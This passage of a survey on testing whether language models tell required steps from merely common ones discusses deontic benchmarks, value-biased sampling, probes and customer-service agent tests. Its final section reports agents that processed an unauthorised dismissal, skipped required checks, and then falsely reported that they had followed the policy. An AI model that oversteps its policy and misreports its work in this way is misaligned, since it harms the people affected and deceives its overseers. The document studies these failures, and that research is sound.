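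This remedy helps someone who wants good labels, but it is less useful for a test. One of the negative examples, "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party", teaches the model that a customary courtesy isn't an obligation, which is part of what the test is supposed to measure.

#### Why how-to text is risky

Instructions often contain words like "must" and "need to", but seldom use them for duties. *The Deontic Gap* observes that "need to" in instructional text usually presents a step as necessary for the task, not as morally required. If a recipe says "you must preheat the oven", a model that relies on keywords would call preheating obligatory. It might also miss the duty to pay in "the customer pays and leaves", which contains no keyword. The same model would still get a perfect score on a test where every duty contains "must" and no optional step does.

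Having a model write the test can make this worse. *The Deontic Gap* compared human and AI text in a large collection of narratives based on news articles and another of answers to questions. On average, the AI text used "must" more often than the human text (3.4 times per 10,000 words versus 2.5) and "have to" less often (1.7 versus 5.3). The pattern depends on the type of writing. In student essays, people used "need to" 7.7 times per 10,000 words, and GPT-4o used it 0.3 times.

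It's safer to describe all the steps in plain verbs ("the shopper takes a basket", "the shopper pays") and keep words like "must" for the question. Testers can then reword the question and check that the answers stay the same. Adding "must" to every step could mislead, because a reader told that "shoppers must take a basket" could reasonably think that this shop has such a rule.

Models can mistake optional actions for required ones even in documents that do state rules. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a system that uses a language model to convert institutional policies into structured data correctly identified 290 of 308 obligations but only 49 of 75 permissions. It labelled 22 of the permissions as obligations. *PolicyKG* attributes the lower accuracy on permissions to the word "may", which can express either permission or possibility. Obligations were also about four times as common as permissions,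 which may have made "obligation" the better guess in unclear cases.

### Catching somebody who breaks a rule

A model that understands a rule should be able to identify what would break it. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in 1966 that tests this ability in people. Players see one side of each of four cards and must turn over only the cards that could reveal an exception to a rule. In the original version, which uses letters and numbers, fewer than 10% of people choose correctly. People do much better when the rule is about what somebody must do.

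Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 80 puzzles with deontic rules and 80 with descriptive ones. One deontic rule is that if it is sunny, the guard is obliged to unlock the door. Each card has the weather on one side and the guard's behaviour on the other:

| Card | Turn it over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Yes | The guard may not have unlocked the door |
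| Rainy | No | The rule doesn't cover rainy days |
| Guard unlocking the door | No | Unlocking never breaks the rule |
| Guard leaving | Yes | If it was sunny, the guard broke the rule |

Three models got this right. Four others, including Llama 3.3 70B, checked the guard unlocking the door but not the guard who was leaving.

The descriptive rules pair things arbitrarily. For example, one rule is that every multiple of 3 has a musical instrument on the back. Every model did better on the deontic rules. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved without worked examples.

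| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The two sets differ in more than duty, so the results don't show that models have a special grasp of it. Guards, nurses and lawyers appear in ordinary text, but numbers with violins on the back rarely do. A fairer comparison would keep the guard and the weather and change only the rule, from "must unlock the door" to "always unlocks the door".

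The sample prompt also blurs the logic by asking which cards to turn over to verify whether the rule "holds true". That makes sense for a descriptive rule, which one exception disproves. But a guard who leaves on a sunny day has broken the duty to unlock the door, not disproved it. If the deontic puzzles used the same wording, the models had to work out that the question was about compliance, and the best ones evidently did.

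Two models were much worse at noticing omissions than forbidden acts. gpt-oss-20b turned over the card showing a breach 92.5% of the time when the breach was doing something forbidden, but only 47.5% of the time when it was failing to do something required. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 100% and 47.5%. Abe and colleagues explain such errors by matching bias, a tendency to choose cards that repeat the words of the rule and to overlook "not". A card showing a forbidden act repeats the rule's words, whereas a card such as "Guard leaving" doesn't mention unlocking. This weakness matters for a test of scripts because skipping an obligatory step is an omission. gpt-oss-120b and both Qwen models caught every breach of either type.

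Abe and colleagues left out rules that give permission, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor is allowed to enter the room", because nobody can break them and the right answer is to turn over no cards. This simplified scoring but removed puzzles that could show whether a model treats an option as a duty. A rule about usual behaviour, such as "If it is sunny, the guard usually unlocks the door", would be just as useful a test. No single card could disprove it, so a model that turned cards over to look for a violation would be treating a habit as a rule.

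### Applying the tax code

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long, real-world rules. In each of its 6,232 problems, a model receives the relevant rules, the facts of a case and a question. Of the problems, 5,314 are yes-or-no questions about American state housing law. The others cover federal tax, airline baggage fees and immigration appeals. In the tax problems called SARA Numeric, the model calculates how much somebody owes. It can answer directly or write a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, which a computer then runs.

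The paper's summary gives results for hard subsets. The best are 44.4% on SARA Numeric, from OpenAI's o3, and a macro-F1 of 46.6 on Housing, from GPT-4.1. Macro-F1 averages how well a model identifies the yes cases and how well it identifies the no cases, on a scale from 0 to 100. The detailed tables contain slightly higher scores, 45.8% on SARA Numeric from GPT-5.2-Codex and 46.8 on Housing from GPT-5.1.

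Dou and colleagues built the hard subsets from problems that o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at least once, and then tested those same models on them. This selection partly explains low scores such as the macro-F1 of 46.6, which is below the roughly 50 that coin tossing would score if yes and no were equally common. These scores don't mean that models get most housing questions wrong. The subsets are also small. SARA Numeric has 35 hard problems, and the 95% confidence interval around o3's 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%.

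Within months, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reported higher scores with the statute in a file that the model could search using software tools, instead of pasted in full into the prompt. The table compares the two arrangements on the hard SARA Numeric problems, using the tool set that helped GPT-5.2 most.

| Model | Statute in the prompt | Statute in a searchable file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8% | 77.1% |
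| GPT-5.1 | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0% | 11.4% |

According to the paper's summary, tools help the leading commercial models and harm open ones, but the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B had the best result here. With the same tools, however, it scored zero on the airline problems. Some of the open models' failures came from exceeding the ten-minute limit on each problem. The 77.1% score replaces the older tax record, but the older housing record remains because the study didn't include Housing. All these models are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably do better.

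The reference programs supplied with the benchmark need checking too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a tax problem about Alice and her spouse, who have a joint taxable income of $42,876. By law they owe $5,535 plus 28% of the amount above $36,900, which comes to $7,208 and matches the stored answer. But the program tests only the upper limits of the middle tax brackets. Their income is also below the upper limits of the higher brackets, so the program derives other amounts of tax for them as well. The flaw doesn't change the answer to this question, but training a model on the program would teach it a faulty version of the law.

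### Knowing that a rule applies

DeonticBench deliberately supplies the rules so that a model needn't rely on what it remembers. Wason's puzzle also states the rule, and the logic problems state what is obligatory or permitted. This is a sensible way to test reasoning, but in everyday life people are rarely given the rules. A diner, for example, has to know without being shown the Theft Act that a rule covers leaving without paying and that no rule requires reading the menu.

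A model could have either of these abilities without the other. It could calculate Alice's tax correctly from the statute but not mention, when helping her plan a market stall, that she may have to declare the income. Another model could know that shoplifting is illegal but make mistakes when applying a long statute about it. Finding the right rule can be hard even when it is in the prompt. Dou and colleagues examined the hard housing problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt, and found that over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule.

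A tester can separate the abilities by asking about the same step with less and less help. The labelled steps from the supermarket would do as material. In this example, a cashier in England is selling wine to a customer who looks about 16:

| What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| The law on selling alcohol, the facts, and the question "May the cashier skip the age check?" | Apply a stated rule |
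| The facts and the same question | Remember the rule and apply it |
| The facts and the question "The queue is long. How can the cashier serve this customer faster?" | Notice that a rule matters at all |

The last question should also include a step that can be skipped without harm, such as small talk about the weather. A good answer drops the small talk and keeps the age check. A model that keeps both may only be repeating the usual routine, and one that drops both has failed to recognize that the age check is required, even if it applied the law correctly when the prompt included it.

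## Separating how common a step is from whether it is required

A model that keeps the age check may have learned that the law requires it, or only that cashiers usually ask. Its answer looks the same either way, because most required steps are also common. Suppose a tester labels 100 steps from shops and restaurants, of which 45 are common and required, 40 are rare and not required, 10 are common but not required, and 5 are rare but required. A program that called every common step required and every rare step optional would get 85 of the 100 right without any information about rules.

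The tester needs many more steps whose frequency suggests the wrong answer. A bigger test with the same mixture wouldn't help, because the program would still score about 85%.

### The four cells of a crossed test

A crossed test includes equal numbers of steps from all four groups. In a supermarket, they might be:

| | Required | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Paying at the till | Taking a basket |
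| **Rare** | Handing back the extra when the cashier gives too much change | Photographing the lemons |

"Required" here means obligatory. Steps that only the goal needs, such as picking up the lemons, go in the right-hand column.

Steps that are rare but required are the hardest to find examples of. Handing back extra change is rare because cashiers seldom make that mistake. But a question about it has to mention the mistake, and perhaps most customers return the money once it has happened. The step would then be rare per shopping trip but common per mistake, and a model could answer correctly from frequency alone. A duty that people often neglect is a stricter test. If a survey found that most shoppers keep quiet when a self-checkout fails to charge them for something, speaking up would be rare both per trip and per mistake, but still required.

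The other cells have the same problem, since few people take a basket for a single lemon. So the tester should write out the whole situation before finding out how often people take the step in it.

The tester can measure how common a step is by watching shoppers or by counting mentions in a large collection of text. The choice matters because reporting bias can make a step that is common in shops rare in writing, and a language model has learned mostly from writing. The safest steps for the test are those that are common by both measures or rare by both.

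### Working out the two effects

Suppose a model answers "required" at these rates, which are invented:

| | Required | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| **Rare** | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A perfect model would have 1 in both cells on the left and 0 in both on the right. To find how much requirement affects this model's answers, the tester compares the cells in each row, where frequency stays the same, and averages the two differences:

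effect of requirement = [(0.95 − 0.55) + (0.60 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.475

Comparing the cells in each column gives the effect of frequency:

effect of frequency = [(0.95 − 0.60) + (0.55 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.425

So whether a step is common affects the model's answers almost as much as whether it is required.

A test with only common required steps, such as paying, and rare optional ones, such as photographing lemons, would hide this, because the model is right about 95% of the steps in each of those cells. In the two mixed cells, it is right about 45% of the common optional steps and 60% of the rare required ones, which averages 52.5%. The model isn't guessing, even though this score is close to chance, because guessing would lead to a similar score in the easy cells. Instead, requirement and frequency push its answers in opposite directions in the mixed cells, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

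The easy test also can't show how much each effect contributes. It measures only their sum, a gap of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A model that answered "required" for 95% of common steps and 5% of rare ones, regardless of whether they were required, would produce the same gap and the same score of 95%.

With 50 steps in each cell and one answer per step, the effect of requirement in this example has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11, which is small enough to show that the model responds to requirement. The test is too small to show that requirement matters more than frequency, because the difference between the two effects is 0.05 (the gap between the two mixed cells, 0.60 − 0.55) and its margin of error is about ±0.19. Reducing that margin to ±0.05 would take about 750 steps per cell.

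The tester should publish all four rates as well as the two effects, because models that make different mistakes can show the same effects. A model that treats rare duties as optional is more dangerous to use for a legal check than one that calls baskets compulsory.

### What people mean by "normal"

It would be a mistake for a tester to sort steps into common and rare by asking people which ones are normal, because "normal" doesn't mean only "frequent". Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe reported in 2017 that people's judgments of normality are partly descriptive and partly prescriptive. When people judge whether somebody is a normal teacher, they consider both what most teachers are like and what a teacher should be like.

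Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues built on this research with experiments on language models in *Exploring Value Biases* (2024). They published a much expanded version as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025).

Sivaprasad and colleagues base their comparison with people on a 2020 study in which Bear, Knobe and three others examined the numbers that come to mind when people think about everyday quantities. For hours of television a day, people's estimates of the average had a mean of 3.38, and their estimates of the ideal had a mean of 1.63. The first number that came to mind had a mean of 2.87, between the two. For 28 of the 39 quantities that Sivaprasad and colleagues reprint, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. It wasn't always between the average and the ideal; for calories, it was slightly below the ideal.

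The same study also used an invented activity, "flubbing", because with real quantities it's hard to know what people have seen and what they approve of. The 1,200 participants saw 100 amounts of flubbing, in minutes, each with a health grade. When large or small amounts got the best grades, the first number that came to participants' minds differed reliably from their estimates of the average. When a middling amount got the best grades, the two numbers were about the same.

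The formula that fitted these answers best multiplies how common an amount is by a term for how good it is:

chance that x comes to mind ∝ frequency of x × e^(value of x)

If two amounts are equally common but one is better by a single unit of value, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely to come to mind. On this account, people combine what is usual and what is good into one answer rather than choosing between them.

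If labellers are asked whether paying and taking a basket are normal, they might rate paying higher because it's required, even in a shop where equal numbers of customers do each. It's better to ask, "Of 100 customers buying ten things here, how many take a basket?" Their estimates could still lean towards what they think customers should do, so actual counts are even better.

However, these experiments concern ideals rather than duties. Someone who watches an extra hour of television has wronged nobody. Bear and Knobe also found that people's views of what is good affect what they call normal, which is the opposite direction of influence from the one a crossed test mainly looks for. The worry about scripts is that how usual a step is affects whether a model calls it required.

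### Glubbing

For language models, Sivaprasad and colleagues renamed the activity "glubbing". GPT-4 received a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, which averaged about 45, with a grade from A+ to D− for each number. In one version, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible and high numbers got the best grades. In another, doctors warned that glubbing for long periods was dangerous and low numbers got the best grades. In a third, numbers in the middle of the range got the best grades. In separate runs, the model either reported the average or picked a number, 100 times for each version.

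| Hours with the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Average of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Middle | 45.01 | 44.95 |
| Low | 44.99 | 36.50 |

GPT-4 could evidently calculate the average, but its picks moved towards the hours with better grades. They moved much further down than up, possibly because the warning was worded more strongly than the praise. The warning cited "serious health risks" and said that only a few minutes a week were safe, while the praise for glubbing was general.

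One objection is that the model may have taken "pick a number" as a request for advice. To check this, Sivaprasad and colleagues tried other instructions, including one telling the model to make sure its number followed the distribution. The picks still averaged 42.86 when low hours were good and 47.83 when high hours were good. The effect also appeared when they changed the made-up word or said that glubbing improved sleep or creativity.

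Llama 3 70B behaved much like GPT-4, but other models were less consistent. Mistral 7B's picks shifted strongly upwards when high hours were good but didn't shift reliably when low hours were good. Mixtral's picks averaged 46.86 when low hours were good, above its own estimate of 45.17 for the average. This difference is listed as statistically significant, but it counts against the theory because it is in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

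The glubbing experiment is still the most useful of these for anyone studying scripts, because it changes the value of an activity while keeping its frequency about the same. A similar design could test obligation, using a story about a town where shops have a green button by the door. In two versions of the story, 90 out of 100 customers press it as they leave, and in the other two only 10 do. In one version of each pair, inspectors fine anyone they catch leaving without pressing it, and in the other nobody minds. The tester then asks how many of the next 100 customers will press the button, and whether a customer in a hurry may leave without pressing it. The first answer should depend mainly on how many customers pressed it in the story, and the second only on whether there are fines.

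A model couldn't have learned the answers from text about real shops, and the story can leave out the word "must", which is enough to sway some models. But the story states the facts, so success would show only that a model can tell a common step from a required one while reading. It might still confuse the two when recalling what it has learned about real shops.

### The answers near three

*Exploring Value Biases* opens with a different experiment, which used 40 everyday quantities from the 2020 study of people. In three separate conversations, GPT-4 gave the average amount, the ideal amount, and "the first number that comes to mind". Sivaprasad and colleagues averaged ten runs of each question and analysed the 36 quantities with consistent results. For 24 of them, the first number was on the same side of the average as the ideal. If each number had been equally likely to fall on either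 side, 24 or more would fall on the ideal side only about 3% of the time.

The individual answers give a different impression:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number | On the ideal side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Dollars to cheat on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 | Yes |
| Times to check a phone in a day | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | No |
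| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.8 | No |

Of GPT-4's 36 first numbers, 25 were between 2 and 4, whether the unit was hours, dollars or per cent. For daily calories, 3.7 is neither average nor ideal. In a second run with the randomness removed, all 40 first numbers were between 2 and 4, and 30 were exactly 3.

Small numbers like these tend to count in the theory's favour because GPT-4 gave an ideal below the average for 30 of the 36 quantities. It gave an ideal of 0 for 19 of the 36, including lies, parking tickets and drunk drivers. For most quantities the average was above 3. A program that answered 3 to every question, without reading it, would have landed on the ideal side of the average 26 times out of 36, compared with 24 for GPT-4. By the same statistical test, the program's result would look even more significant, with a probability of about 0.6%. GPT-4's score is therefore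 no evidence that its answers mix the average with the ideal.

The question may also have been flawed because it asked for "the number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day", which could mean either how much people watch or how much they should watch.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also compared how far people's and GPT-4's first numbers moved towards the ideal for each quantity. They found a correlation of −0.02 and concluded that the model's values don't match those of humans. Comparing the ideals directly is more informative, because even a model that answered 3 for every quantity would be unlikely to match anyone's pattern. People's average ideal was exactly 0 for only one quantity. For the share of high school students who drink underage, their average ideal was 13.71%, whereas GPT-4 gave 0.

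#### The larger experiment

The later version clearly improves on the experiment by repeating it with 500 quantities from ten areas of life and asking how much TV "a person watches in a day". GPT-4's answer was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of 444 quantities (68%), excluding failures and cases where the average and the ideal were the same. Most other models produced similar results, from 54% for Llama 2 7B before post-training to 78% for Llama 3 70B after it. The share was higher after post-training in all five Llama models tested both before and after. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that post-training shifts models towards behaviour people endorse.

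*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' own summary, tells practitioners to treat a model's samples as "opinions with a moral tilt". If that's right, a tester who asks a model to act out a typical shopping trip shouldn't take the result as evidence of what the model knows about shoppers' behavior.

304 out of 444 is overwhelming by the usual test, but that test assumes that an answer with no pull towards the ideal is equally likely to fall on either side of the average. That assumption failed in the smaller experiment. A fairer baseline would be answers that can't reflect an ideal, such as a fixed number or the model's own answers shuffled among quantities with the same unit. The tester could then count how often these land on the ideal side.

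*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a rival explanation, tracing a failure of sampling to the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions. Such a model may be able to describe how a quantity varies among people, but it keeps giving the same few answers when asked to draw a single value. This could explain the threes without any role for values, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern, since several models showed the tilt before post-training, including Llama 3 70B at 73%. A tester can avoid some of the problem by asking the model for a whole distribution, such as how many shoppers in 100 would take a basket, a trolley or neither.

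The evidence for mixing is stronger when a model rates descriptions, a task that doesn't involve sampling. GPT-4 rated Bear and Knobe's descriptions of teachers, dogs, salads and other things on how average, how ideal and how good an example each one was. A teacher who captivates her students and helps them get into good colleges scored 1 out of 7 for being average, 7 for being ideal and 6.67 as an example of a high school teacher. A dull teacher who basically knows her subject scored 4.5 for being average but 3.83 as an example. In 39 of 46 cases, the rating as an example differed from the rating as average in the direction of the ideal.

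The word "good" isn't the whole explanation. A "good example" can mean one worth following, but the captivating teacher also scored 6.5 when the question was whether she was a prototypical example. The effect had limits, since a well-behaved toy dog with purple fur and gigantic ears scored 0 for being average and 4.5 for being ideal, but only 1.33 as an example of a dog.

These results come from models that are now well behind the best. They are fair evidence that such models confuse what is usual with what is good, but they don't show whether the models confuse what is usual with what is required.

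### Probing for requirement with frequency held equal

A model could distinguish obligatory steps from customary ones internally even if its answers confuse them, and a probe might detect this. A simple way to build a probe is to record the model's activations for many steps of each kind, average them within each kind, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, and the tester scores a new step by how far its activations lie along that direction.

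The arithmetic of the crossed test carries over. Let CR be the average activations for common required steps, CN for common steps that aren't required, and RR and RN for the corresponding rare steps. Then:

requirement direction = [(CR − CN) + (RR − RN)] / 2

frequency direction = [(CR − RR) + (CN − RN)] / 2

If the tester has only the two easy cells, the only difference they can calculate is CR − RN, which is the sum of these two directions. A probe built from that sum could sort new steps accurately by frequency alone.

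Having equal numbers of steps in the four cells doesn't fully equalize frequency, because the cells are broad. If 99% of customers pay and 60% take a basket, both steps are common but a probe could still use the difference. Each required step therefore needs a partner from the same routine that isn't required but is about as frequent, both in life and in text. It also helps to check how probable the model itself finds the two steps at that point in the routine, since this reflects what the model has actually learned. (The wording affects this probability, so the sentences should be about equally long and plain.)

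A demanding test is to train the probe only on common steps, such as paying and taking a basket, and try it on rare ones, such as handing back change and photographing lemons. A probe that detects whether a step is required should still work. One that relies on small differences in frequency among common steps will probably classify nearly all the rare steps as optional.

Other explanations need their own controls:

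| What the probe may have picked up | Control |
|---|---|
| Quirks of the training examples | Test it on whole routines that it hasn't been trained on, and retrain it with shuffled labels, which should bring its score down to chance |
| Words such as "pay" or "receipt" | Train a classifier on the words alone and see whether it does as well |
| What the goal needs | Include steps such as picking up the lemons, which are necessary but not obligatory |
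| How bad an omission sounds | Include trivial duties, and harmless-sounding steps whose omission has unpleasant results, such as checking the eggs for cracks |
| Moral or emotional language | Describe duties in neutral terms and some optional steps in emotional ones |

Shuffled labels matter because probes have so many adjustable parameters. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes with 2,049 parameters on 64 sentences each. A probe with that many parameters can usually sort its training sentences perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its performance on new sentences is informative.

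#### Probes for moral content

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three small open models to detect six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe learned to separate moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. The six resulting directions were distinct but partly similar. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, pairs of them averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

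The comparison with non-moral concepts is a good control because it suggests that the shared part isn't just a difference between sentences about striking subjects and sentences about dull ones. Reblitz-Richardson also retrained each probe on 200 resampled versions of its training sentences to check whether the probe's direction was stable. But the shared part might reflect emotional salience more than morality, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

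These probes detect whether a sentence has moral content, not whether the act it describes is required. They could classify a sentence about paying a debt and one about stealing from a friend as both having moral content. They might classify a required but unremarkable step, such as giving the correct date on a form, as neutral. Frequency could also contribute to the result, because the neutral sentences don't have to describe acts as common as those in the moral sentences they are paired with.

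Yu and colleagues made a comparison closer to the one needed here. They subtracted the average activations for breaches of social convention from those for moral violations, and tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled for moral content. In seven models without post-training, directions for all five kinds of moral concern separated posts better than chance. The separation could be weak, since the paper establishes only that scores were above 0.55 (chance is 0.5) at whichever layer worked best.

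The directions were also more reliable in some layers than in others. In the smaller Llama model before post-training, posts with moral content scored below the social-convention baseline in 33% of layers, the reverse of what should happen. After post-training, this happened in only 4% of layers. Testing a single layer could therefore easily give an unrepresentative result.

Comparing moral violations with conventional ones partly controls for oddness, since both kinds of act are unusual. But the acts also differ in seriousness and in whether anyone gets hurt. More importantly, the comparison includes no ordinary customary steps. A direction that separates cruelty from bad manners may not separate paying, which is required, from taking a basket, which is only customary. Queuing is especially difficult because a social norm makes it obligatory, yet this comparison would group pushing in with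 harmless eccentricity.

#### Changing the activity to see what it does

Besides reading activations, Yu and colleagues added a moral direction to a model's activity while it answered a questionnaire about moral values, and varied how much they added. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. Changing activity along these directions can therefore change a model's answers, but the model may not use the same directions without the intervention.

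The same intervention could show whether a probe for requirement still picks up frequency. The tester would add the requirement direction while the model processes a passage about a shopper taking a basket, then ask whether the shopper may go without one and how many shoppers in 100 take one. If the direction represents only requirement, the model should become more likely to answer that the shopper needs a basket, while its estimate of how many shoppers take one should stay about the same. If the estimate also rises, the direction probably still includes frequency. Adding the frequency direction should raise the estimate without making the model more likely to answer that the shopper needs a basket.

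## Testing which steps a model keeps, skips or copies when it acts

A model can answer every question about a routine correctly and still skip a required step when it carries the routine out. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 office work governed by a staff handbook that allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them sent an email ordering that an employee be dismissed immediately. In one run, the model searched for written authorisation from the two named people, noted that there was none, and processed the dismissal anyway.

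Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much. In nearly every failed run in that study, the model ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Testers therefore have to check what agents did, looking for required steps they dropped and optional steps they copied.

A test that looks for only one of these mistakes rewards agents that copy everything or agents that do as little as possible. The useful figure is how much more often an agent keeps required steps than unrequired ones when both are equally inconvenient. The rates in this example are invented:

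| Agent | Keeps required steps | Keeps unrequired steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Forgets steps at random | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Does as little as possible | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Tells them apart | 95% | 20% | 75 points |

### Checks that a policy demands

Most research on dropped steps puts an agent in customer service. The agent chats with a simulated customer, uses software tools to read and change records, and has a written policy to follow. The well-known test τ-bench and its successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench, work this way and score a run mainly by whether it ends with the right result. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the top score in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* listing on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, for GPT-5.1. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host models, so this isn't necessarily the best any model can do.

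A correct result is weak evidence that the agent made the required checks. Suppose a policy requires an identity check before a refund. If the customer is honest, the refund looks the same in the records whether or not the agent checked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists what counts as skipping such a check: opening an account with only a name, leaving out a required security question, or accepting weaker identification than the policy requires.

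In *AgentOrca*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by examining the order of an agent's actions. They wrote each rule in plain language for the agent and in code for the grader, and built 663 tasks set in places such as a bank, a library and a motor vehicle department. In some tasks, the customer doesn't meet the conditions for a request and the agent should refuse it. To pass, an agent has to respect every condition, leave the database in the right state, and make each required check before it acts. The last requirement catches agents that skip a check but guess correctly. The grader also accepts alternative checks, so a driver can prove their identity with either a password or a social security number.

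GPT-4o passed 69% of these tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%. *SOPBench* (2025), a larger version with over 900 tasks, followed three months later. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best of the 18 models tested, and other strong models passed between 30% and 50%. All of these models are now old.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often more recent agents get the right result without doing a required check. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, so the agent should look up the booking time. Some agents took the customer's word instead, and reached the right result because the customer was telling the truth.

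Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models 200 times each and focused on runs in which the agent changed a record. In 8% to 17% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent got the right result without looking up something it was supposed to verify. The count is lenient because an agent passes if it obtained the information earlier for any reason. For example, an agent that opened the booking only to find the destination would get credit for checking the date.

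A customer's claims can affect whether an agent checks. Rabinovich and colleagues also describe a booking assistant for a clinic whose prices depend on membership. When a patient gave a customer number and claimed to be a gold member, almost every agent worked out the price without looking up the membership. Such an agent may well have learned that the discount requires membership, but it wrongly accepts the claim as proof. Asking an agent which steps are obligatory wouldn't reveal this mistake.

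### When every line of a policy counts the same

Inspecting each step creates another problem, because policies contain trivial rules as well as serious ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined τ²-bench runs with perfect scores and found 11 cases in which an agent did a sum itself although the policy required a calculator tool. In one, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. A much more common violation was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which occurred 449 times in Claude's runs.

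*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 τ³-bench runs by GLM-4.7-Flash, and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. These totals are hard to interpret because the policies include guidelines on how to communicate with customers, so some of the runs counted may contain nothing that a customer would complain about.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties its checks to specific regulations. In one task, a customer tells a bank about an unauthorised payment. Under US rules, a bank that wants written confirmation of a spoken report has to say so at the time and give an address. An agent that files the dispute without mentioning this produces the same record as one that explains it. The test has 120 tasks across banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits.

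| Model | Right result | Right result and all required steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% also passed every check along the way. The gap was among the widest in banking, where the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%.

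These figures are low partly because a single failed check, however minor, fails the run. A language model judged the checks that involve wording, and 329 of the 466 runs that had the right result but failed on procedure failed only on its judgments. It doesn't seem to have been far too harsh, since an expert who also marked 120 runs agreed with 95% of the failures it recorded. However, the researchers had used those runs to refine the judge, and the experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, not lawyers.

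The checks also mix legal duties with the benchmark's own rules, such as who may submit a form. In one comparison, GPT-5.4's score fell from 20.8% to 0.8% when it could submit forms itself. After Yu and colleagues removed the checks specific to that arrangement, the score was 18.3%, so most of the drop came from those checks. Anyone using the benchmark to study obligation would need to score legal duties and the benchmark's own rules separately.

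*HANDBOOK.md* is just as strict. Its 65 tasks come with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and each task changes some of the rules so that a model can't rely on having seen them before. Tasks have about 13 criteria on average, and a run fails if it misses any of them. Some criteria check that the agent didn't do forbidden things. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 36.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 23.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 21.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.0%. Newer models would probably do better. If runs that miss one criterion also count as passes, Opus 4.8's pass rate rises to about 46%, but Panavas and colleagues point out that the missed criterion is frequently a safeguard such as an approval.

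### Why steps go missing

Two failures from *HANDBOOK.md* had very different causes. In a pharmacy task, the handbook forbade submitting a request to an insurer if the patient's lab results were more than six months old. The results were one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the file, sent the request, and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. In a finance task, a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense, which the handbook didn't allow. Claude Opus 4.8 found the approval and looked up who had posted it, but confused the analyst with the finance controller and accepted the approval.

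Neither failure shows that the model considered the rule optional.

Models also leave out steps when there is no rule to disregard. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models simple arithmetic procedures with every step written out. On average, the models' first answers were right 63% of the time for 5-step procedures and 20% of the time for 95-step procedures, and many outputs contained fewer steps than the procedure did. A model can therefore leave out a step without having judged it optional.

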